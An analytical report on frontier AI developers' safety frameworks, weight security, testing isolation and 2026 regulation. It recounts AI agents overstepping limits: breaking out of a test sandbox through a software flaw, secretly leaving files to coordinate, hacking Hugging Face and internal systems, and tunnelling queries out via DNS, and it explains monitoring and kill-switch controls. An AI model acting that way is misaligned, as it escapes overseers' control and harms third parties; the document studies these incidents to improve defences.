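| OpenAI, Critical | Halt until OpenAI has specified a standard | Halt until OpenAI has specified a standard | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk |
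| Microsoft, high | Secure against most cybercrime groups and insiders | Pause if Microsoft can't reduce the risk enough | Second rating of low or medium |
| Microsoft, critical | The strongest security, still under development | Pause if Microsoft can't reduce the risk enough | Second rating of low or medium |
| Google, critical levels | Recommended level, or another that Google judges adequate | Protections for high-risk internal use, at the research levels | Acceptable remaining risk, supported by a safety case |

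### Protecting the weights

Anthropic and Microsoft define security for model weights mainly by the attackers it should stop. Anthropic's Level 2 was meant to stop most opportunistic attackers, Level 3 criminals and other groups without government backing, and Level 4 governments. Microsoft's high level is meant to protect against insiders, including some of those Anthropic removed from the attackers Level 3 had to stop, just before it first applied that level.

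For models rated high risk, Microsoft encrypts the weights, limits who can access them and, where appropriate, hires outsiders to try to steal them. For those rated critical, it expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

The speed limit works because weights are very large files. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte. A thief could copy them in about 13 minutes over a connection that carries 1.25 gigabytes a second. At one megabyte a second, the theft would take more than 11 days, which gives the company much longer to notice. Staff could still read the model's answers over the slower connection because text files are so small.

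A speed limit does little against a model that breaks out by itself, because the model can do damage elsewhere by sending a few short commands.

### Why early tests can be dangerous

To measure a model's full hacking ability, testers remove its refusals, give it tools and let it work for hours. Those conditions would also help it escape. Testers don't know whether the model is capable enough to make this unsafe until they run the test, so they need isolation that would contain the most capable model they could plausibly have, rather than the one they expect.

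An unfinished model is riskier because its safety training may be incomplete. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safeguards, gives two more reasons for strict controls during research. Researchers sometimes run a model at a larger scale than customers do, such as when 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Models also take huge numbers of actions in training without a person checking each one. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 attempts, a run with ten million attempts would produce about 100 such cases.

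### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. The main model involved was a research prototype about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release the prototype.

The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, but it could reach Artifactory, a service that supplied software components to OpenAI's research machines. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to get online. They also left files there as messages to one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate. On 4 July Artifactory became unstable and stopped working, and the next day OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident.

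By then, the agents had also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full hacking ability, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI anticipated something close to this in April 2025, when it wrote in its Preparedness Framework that a model able to get past isolation and monitoring "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks".

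CyberScoop reported that the behavior had already appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments. The agents had also entered other organizations' systems.

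Constantin reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company wasn't monitoring the prototype because it had underestimated the model's abilities. This is a basic weakness of tying safeguards to expected ability. If a company expects too little of a model, it leaves out the monitoring that could have revealed the mistake.

Fortune (2026) reported that some AI safety experts thought OpenAI might already have crossed its own red lines. A model that finds an unknown flaw and uses it to get into another company's systems, without anyone choosing the target, appears to meet the second condition for Critical. But the condition requires "hardened targets", and a shared service inside a research cluster may not qualify. OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access, which dealt with the immediate danger but didn't settle the model's category.

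The most useful change afterwards was probably that OpenAI now applies its strictest security to every cyber-related workload, whichever model is involved. Its new monitoring rule for training and tests with tools still depended on ability, since it covered models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above. If OpenAI had again mistaken a strong prototype for a weak one, it might not have applied the monitoring rule, but the security rule would still have covered a hacking test.

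OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, which seems right. Better isolation might have contained these agents, but they would still have looked for a way out, and the next model would be better at finding one.

Meta had the same problem as OpenAI. In August it disclosed that a model under development had hacked an outside system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on US Rep. Lieu's congressional website. An independent testing company had set up the environment incorrectly and left the model with internet access. A developer that outsources a dangerous test therefore also depends on the testing company to isolate the model.

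### The September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent was working on a training task that involved searching for information. It found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. A network that blocks ordinary web traffic may still allow DNS lookups, which can carry short pieces of text.

日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected the incident within 15 minutes and a person began checking it three minutes later. Staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added blocks in two independent layers of the network.

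This went much better than in July. The monitors worked, the contact was minor, and OpenAI stopped far more than the one job that had gone wrong. But the human decision was slow. In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. Either this alert had a lower priority or staff missed that target by a wide margin.

OpenAI has since dealt with part of the delay. If its monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet, they now stop the job automatically. A central system called Control Room can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the machines that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include an off switch in their program. For frontier research, the output also stops if Control Room fails.

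The remaining 35 seconds arise because machines store their permission to run and check it again only after a short time. OpenAI is working to eliminate this delay, but when a problem still needs a person's judgment, 35 seconds is a small part of the total.

No new risk category prompted the July or September changes. A company that improved its isolation only after a model crossed a threshold would have missed the reason for both.

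### Starting before the safeguards are needed

Suppose a company needs nine months to build the safeguards for its next category, and it forecasts that its models will reach the threshold in twelve months, give or take six. The models could reach the threshold as early as month six, in which case the safeguards would be three months late even if the company started today. The company could wait three months before starting only if the models took at least the full twelve months.

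If the range from month 6 to month 18 is a 90 percent interval and the errors follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation is roughly 3.6 months (6/1.645).

| When work starts | Safeguards ready | Chance that the threshold comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Today | Month 9 | 21% |
| In 1 month | Month 10 | 29% |
| In 2 months | Month 11 | 39% |
| In 3 months | Month 12 | 50% |

The company must start now, and even then it has about a one-in-five chance of finishing late. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, it would have needed to start three months ago. If building takes a year instead of nine months, which is not unusual for a large engineering project, starting now gives only a 50 percent chance of finishing in time.

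Starting early can waste money. If a model reaches the threshold in month 18, the safeguards will have been ready nine months before the company needed them. The early spending is usually not all wasted, because better isolation and weight security also protect the company's existing models.

In this example, a company that waited for a formal finding would always be nine months late. OpenAI's rule is better because work begins once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, but the time gained depends on how early someone makes that judgment. For Astra, less than four weeks separated the first warning from the Critical finding. About two months before OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, Coulton reported the company's plan to assume that new models could be High. Anthropic decided to prepare Level 3 protections about three months before it released Claude Opus 4.

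Both companies may have started some of the work before those dates. Still, a company can't get nine months' notice from a rule about a particular model if it starts and finishes that model in less time. For slow projects, the forecast has to cover the whole series of models, including ones that don't exist yet.

Anthropic once had a rule that did this for automated research. The company planned to have Level 3 security finished, or nearly so, by the time its models could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model can do those tasks long before it can replace a researcher, so Anthropic could measure the warning sign directly instead of relying only on a predicted date. It would still have to start building the security before models reached that mark, but a mistake in timing would matter less because models would be further from being able to replace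 a researcher.

If the safeguards are late anyway, the company can hold the model back, which in the worst case above means a three-month delay. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed for such a gap by requiring the company to reduce the risk promptly with temporary measures. These measures can help, but they are also an easy way to keep a product on schedule, so a company should choose them before it needs them.

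### Safety cases and reviews between stages

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organized argument, designed to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A test score can be evidence in such an argument, but the argument also has to explain why the score matters, which assumptions it depends on and what would happen if they were wrong.

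Google uses a safety case to judge the remaining risk of a model that has reached one of its critical levels. In guidelines from 28 September, while its training was paused, OpenAI proposed extending safety cases to frontier reinforcement learning runs. Developers would have to document these runs before continuing them. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misaligned behavior.

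OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star." It acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of ability brings unprecedented complexity.

A case for a training run is hard to make because the model it concerns doesn't exist yet. If a company's strongest current model has spent weeks attacking its isolation and failed, that is good evidence that the isolation will hold against that model, but the next one may be far better at breaking out, as Astra was than its predecessor on Sandbox Bench. The company would have to show that the barriers have a wide margin, or repeat the attack with new checkpoints as the run continues. OpenAI already has its strongest models attack its barriers continually, so it could add checkpoints from the run.

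Even an imperfect written case would be better than an undocumented judgment. If one had been required before the July breach, someone at OpenAI would have had to explain why an unmonitored model with reduced safeguards and access to a shared service couldn't reach the internet, and a reviewer might well have asked about the shared service.

Under the approach OpenAI described in November, a model also needs a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Each review covers the model and its safeguards. If the evidence isn't good enough, the company may stop training or postpone the release.

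During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment to prevent harm. It runs each model in a sandbox with limited permissions, inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer that separates the work from the real one), on a cluster cut off from the internet.

Most of that isolation ends when staff start using the model for real work. The model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before this, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can spot bad intentions in its reasoning. In some tests, it replays records of past programming work to see how the new model would behave. OpenAI also installs the same filters against cyber and biological misuse that customers will get. By default, employees who use its coding agent must run a tool that sends risky actions back to them for a decision.

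The move from research to staff use probably deserves the strictest review, because the company gives up its strongest protection and relies on the one it trusted least in the previous stage. Release adds many more users, some of them malicious. OpenAI prepares for it by running more attacks on its safeguards, having outsiders test its most capable models, and reviewing the alerts from internal use again. After release, investigators can look for patterns across several accounts that a filter that checks one request at a time would miss.

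All these reviews are internal, so outsiders generally don't see the argument before the model moves on.

### Removing part of the ability

A developer can also try to make the model itself less dangerous. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web, this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent.

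The model now fails 19 percent of the tasks, twice as many as before, but Moonshot removed only about a sixth of the 57.5-point improvement over the previous model. Much of the skill needed for hacking is ordinary programming skill, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product.

The reduction changes the category only if it takes the model below the threshold. If the threshold were 85 percent on this test, Moonshot would have taken the model below it, but if it were 60 percent, the model would need the same safeguards as before. The drop in the average also doesn't show which tasks the model can no longer do. Losing the ability to do the hardest steps of an attack would reduce the risk much more than losing the ability to do easy ones.

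Moonshot published this model's weights in November, so it can't monitor how people use their copies or cut off an account. Removing material has a big advantage here because the knowledge is missing from every copy. Someone with the right data could fine-tune it back in, which would probably take more work than removing a refusal but far less than training a new model.

For a company that keeps its weights private, filtering the training data makes sense as an additional safeguard, but it can't replace the other safeguards when the filtered model still scores 81 percent.

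### Costs to users and defenders

Safeguards against hackers also hinder the people hackers attack. TechCentral.ie reported that Hugging Face couldn't use American commercial models to analyze the July breach because the analysis meant feeding them large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. A filter that checks only this material can easily misclassify an investigation as an attack.

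Even a fairly accurate filter will mostly block legitimate requests if malicious ones are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million security-related requests are malicious, and the filter blocks 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. It blocks 900 malicious requests and 49,950 legitimate ones, so about 98 percent of the requests it blocks are legitimate. Making the filter less strict would block fewer legitimate users but let more attacks through.

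Vetting users avoids some of this trade-off because the developer can give known defenders more access without relaxing the filter for everyone else. OpenAI does this in cybersecurity with Daybreak and in the life sciences with a specialized model called Rosalind. It argues that defenders have only a short time to use advanced models to find and fix flaws before similar capabilities for attack become widely available. If that is right, withholding the strongest models from defenders also creates a security risk, which grows with every month that their software stays unrepaired.

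The argument is weaker for a model's first few weeks. A model can find a flaw in hours, but fixing it and getting everyone to install the fix can take much longer. Meanwhile, one careless or dishonest vetted user could use the same ability in an attack. Starting with a small group and expanding it as fixes go out, as OpenAI did with Astra, is a sensible compromise.

Vetting also favors organizations that the developer already knows. OpenAI invited Hugging Face into its private testing program after the breach had made the need obvious. A hospital or volunteer software project under attack for the first time needs help within hours and may have no account to upgrade. Developers should therefore approve emergency responders in advance to use the restricted models on behalf of such victims.

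## New evidence after release, and what the law requires

A company usually bases a model's risk category on tests it ran over a few days or weeks before launch. Customers may then use the model for a year or more. People may learn to do more with the model during that time, even if its weights stay the same.

### How an assessment goes out of date

Someone outside the company may build a better scaffold, which can greatly improve a model's performance. The best public scaffold almost doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified.

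Customers can also connect a model to new tools, such as laboratory equipment. If the developer lets them fine-tune the model, they may teach it specialist skills or train away some of its refusals.

Attackers and outside testers find weaknesses that the company missed in its safeguards. Suppose five teams look for a particular weakness before release, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of finding it. The chance that at least one team finds it is about 23 percent. If a hundred equally skilled groups try after release, that chance is over 99 percent.

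A better scaffold may show that the model can do more than the company thought, in which case its risk category could be wrong. A way around the model's refusals shows instead that the safeguards are weaker than the company thought. Under OpenAI's system, the category would then stay the same, but the decision to release the model might no longer be justified.

### When developers reopen an assessment

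The rules at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft call for a new assessment in many cases when the company changes a model or gives customers new ways to use it. It is less clear what happens when someone outside the company publishes a better scaffold for an unchanged model. OpenAI plans to reassess its evaluations "as needed" when elicitation methods improve. Microsoft's screening every six months could detect the improvement if its testers used the new scaffold. Anthropic could correct an old judgment in its regular Risk Reports.

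For models that fall under EU law, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also requires the company to reassess a model and update its report to regulators if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". The framework's examples are further post-training, riskier integration into OpenAI's products and a serious incident. OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update.

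Between full assessments, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for instance when it has reason to believe a model's risk has changed. This wording is weak because OpenAI could run no such tests for a year and still follow its own document.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

The best-known category changes in these two years, including those for Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra, came at or before launch. It is much harder to find a case where later evidence raised the category of a model already on sale.

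Evidence found after release has changed safeguards and access more visibly than risk categories. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese government was using Anthropic's coding tool to attack about thirty organizations. The company closed the accounts and improved its detection methods. Its policy had no capability threshold for cyberattacks at the time, so the discovery couldn't have shown that the model had crossed one.

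Evidence from public use can also be reassuring, as it was in METR's review of Claude Opus 4.6.

Companies rarely reclassify a model after release, probably because they bring out new models every few months and their testers have more reason to examine the next one. Another likely reason is that companies have treated some models near a threshold as if they had crossed it, so later evidence would only confirm the category.

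Companies also have reasons to avoid raising a released model's category. Doing so may mean admitting that the model has lacked the required safeguards since its release, and restricting a product that customers depend on. Fixing a filter or banning some accounts is much easier. Companies may also have reassessed models privately, since they publish most of their test results at launch and have few duties to publish later ones.

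### Retesting by outsiders

Outside laboratories don't have these incentives. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents the Shanghai AI Laboratory's updated tests of 13 released models from Chinese and American companies. The laboratory covered seven areas of risk in 2025 and updated five of them in February 2026: cyberattacks, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, and self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other machines.

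They repeat the work partly because models improve quickly. They cite METR's estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every seven months. At that pace, that length grows 3.3-fold in a year, so an annual report would be badly out of date before the next one appeared.

One of their own findings was soon out of date. On a set of hacking challenges, the models solved easy and medium tasks but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex analysis of unfamiliar software. They typically succeeded on the first try or not at all. Testing ended on 31 January 2026, and by early September Astra had completed its day-long attack on a hardened browser.

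The Shanghai reports are more useful for following frontier models than for reassessing old ones. The 2026 edition has newer models and harder tests, including 17 additional cyberattack scenarios, so a reader can't tell from the two editions whether an older model has become more dangerous with better tools. To find out, the laboratory could keep a few old models in every edition and test them with both the old scaffold and the best new one.

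Outsiders who test a model after release often have only the public version, which may refuse dangerous requests. Government institutes may get deeper access by agreement. But the UK AI Security Institute has no regulation to enforce, as the EU safety rules' drafters note in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. So it can publish an alarming result but can't make the developer change the model's risk category.

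### Open weights

A company that hosts its own model can respond to new evidence by adding a filter, closing accounts or withdrawing the model. None of this affects weights that people have already downloaded, which they can keep using and sharing even if the company deletes the official files.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a safety margin that looked large at release can run out with no way to restore it. Suppose the model is at a tenth of the dangerous level, measured in effective compute. Anthropic once estimated informally that better post-training multiplies effective compute by about three each year. If people could apply all of that progress to the old weights, the model would reach the dangerous level after ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, years. It would take longer if some of the new methods didn't suit an old model.

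The developer therefore has to look for the worst plausible outcome before release, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. Later evidence can still help governments warn potential victims and strengthen other defenses.

Liu and colleagues cite data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, which suggest that open models accounted for about a third of the service's token use in late 2025. Seven of the 13 models they tested had open weights.

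Open weights make retesting easier. A researcher can run exactly the same model years later and fine-tune it without the developer's permission, whereas a company may change or retire a hosted model. Outsiders may therefore learn the most about open-weight models, which are also the hardest to control.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in the EU. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies can follow the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply, although following it isn't conclusive proof. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its safety and security chapter. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter's minimum standard went far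 beyond industry practice at the time.

A company that signs the Code must test a model throughout its life, including during development. It chooses "trigger points" for lighter tests, such as automated benchmarks, and must justify its choice of trigger points in its safety framework. The triggers can depend on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power available to users, or the model's tools. If the results warrant it, the company must test more thoroughly or carry out a full assessment. The company can't abandon triggers, but it could choose ones that are far apart.

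The company must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Outsiders could later check such a forecast if it were public, but the company sends it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The public gets only a summary of the framework, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. OpenAI's public summary contains no dates.

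Another rule may already be a problem for OpenAI. For each major risk, a company's framework must include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. In OpenAI's May 2026 framework, the highest cyber tier, Tier 3, matches the Critical threshold. Astra has presumably reached it, so OpenAI needs to define a fourth tier.

Before release, the company gives the AI Office a Model Report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would make that explanation fail. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. This could be:

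- further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer;
- a change in how people use the model;
- a serious incident or near miss, including one with a similar model;
- a better testing method, or a discovery that casts doubt on the original tests.

The last of these covers a better scaffold for an unchanged model, a case that most company rules leave unclear. If the company itself plans to change a model on the market in a way that triggers an update, it must finish the new assessment before making the change. Otherwise, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish it.

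Companies also have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's abilities, behavior and tools haven't changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if it is about as safe as a model already judged safe. An older model can therefore fall outside the six-month rule even if millions of people still use it.

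The Code also requires companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, its chain of thought where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. If a model's risk becomes unacceptable, the company must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. If the weights have been published, a recall can stop only further official distribution.

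The European Commission enforces the AI Act. Its powers to demand information, examine models and order recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code's drafters warned in 2025 that the Commission's AI safety unit needed to grow to about 100 people to do this work well.

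### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. The AGORA database of AI laws reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe their capability thresholds, but the law doesn't set the thresholds or the timing of tests. If a developer makes an important change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons.

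The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a new or "substantially modified" model. Each company describes in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. This rule does not require a new report if somebody else's scaffold makes an unchanged model more dangerous.

California also requires large developers to send a state agency summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Most definitions of such an incident involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might count only if the model had deceived its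 developer to get around the developer's controls.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of this, including the thresholds for compute and revenue and the rule for new or substantially modified models. But it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and they must report on internal use quarterly unless the state agrees to another schedule. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an April 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a new office in the state's financial regulator can add reporting rules.

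The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it didn't yet bind anyone in early December 2026. New York is still setting up enforcement. In September, Spangler (2026) reported the oversight office's first full-time hire in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) covered the opening of registration in November, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported a new enforcement team a week later. Registration covers a company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not what its models can do.

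Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

| | EU Code and AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Enforcement powers due from August 2026 | In force | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
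| Tests during development | At trigger points the company chooses | As the company's framework describes | As the company's framework describes |
| Forecast of the next risk tier | Required, for the AI Office | None | None |
| New report on an unchanged model | If new evidence undermines the old one | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
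| Enforcer | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general and the new office |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for registration failures |

For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the largest European fine would be €600 million. A state penalty of $1 million would hardly affect its finances, though a lawsuit could damage its reputation and force it to hand over evidence.

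### Whether the law would have changed the category sooner

With Astra, OpenAI disclosed more than these rules required, and earlier. It concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical and announced this the next day. California required a public report only at launch, almost four weeks later. OpenAI could have sent the state any summary of the risk from internal use up to three months later, in confidence. Under the EU Code, the Model Report was due when OpenAI put Astra on the European market. If that happened on 3 September, the AI Office could have accepted a shorter interim report and let OpenAI send the full one as late as 24 September.

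The laws would matter more if a company wanted to hide such a finding. In California, a large developer that rated a model Critical and left this out of its launch report would risk a penalty, a protection the public doesn't get from a voluntary framework.

The state laws also make a company's promises enforceable, but only those in the framework it publishes to comply with the laws. OpenAI names its Frontier Governance Framework as that document in California. Its promise to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards is in the separate Preparedness Framework, so the attorney general might struggle to enforce it. The attorney general could still sue if OpenAI made a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. These penalties also give companies a reason to weaken their promises, for example by writing "may" instead of "will".

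The EU's forecasting rule could have made the biggest difference. If OpenAI had told the AI Office in the spring that it expected a Tier 3 cyber model by late summer, officials could have asked why its training environments weren't ready. If it had predicted 2027, officials would have learned from the August warning that its forecasts underestimated progress. But the Commission's enforcement powers were due to start only five days before that warning, so Astra was hardly a fair test of them.

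None of these rules requires a company to announce promptly that a model may have reached a higher category. Lawmakers could require companies to tell the regulator within five days of concluding that they can't rule this out, and to publish the finding as soon as it is safe. OpenAI took one day with Astra, so a five-day deadline would be practical.
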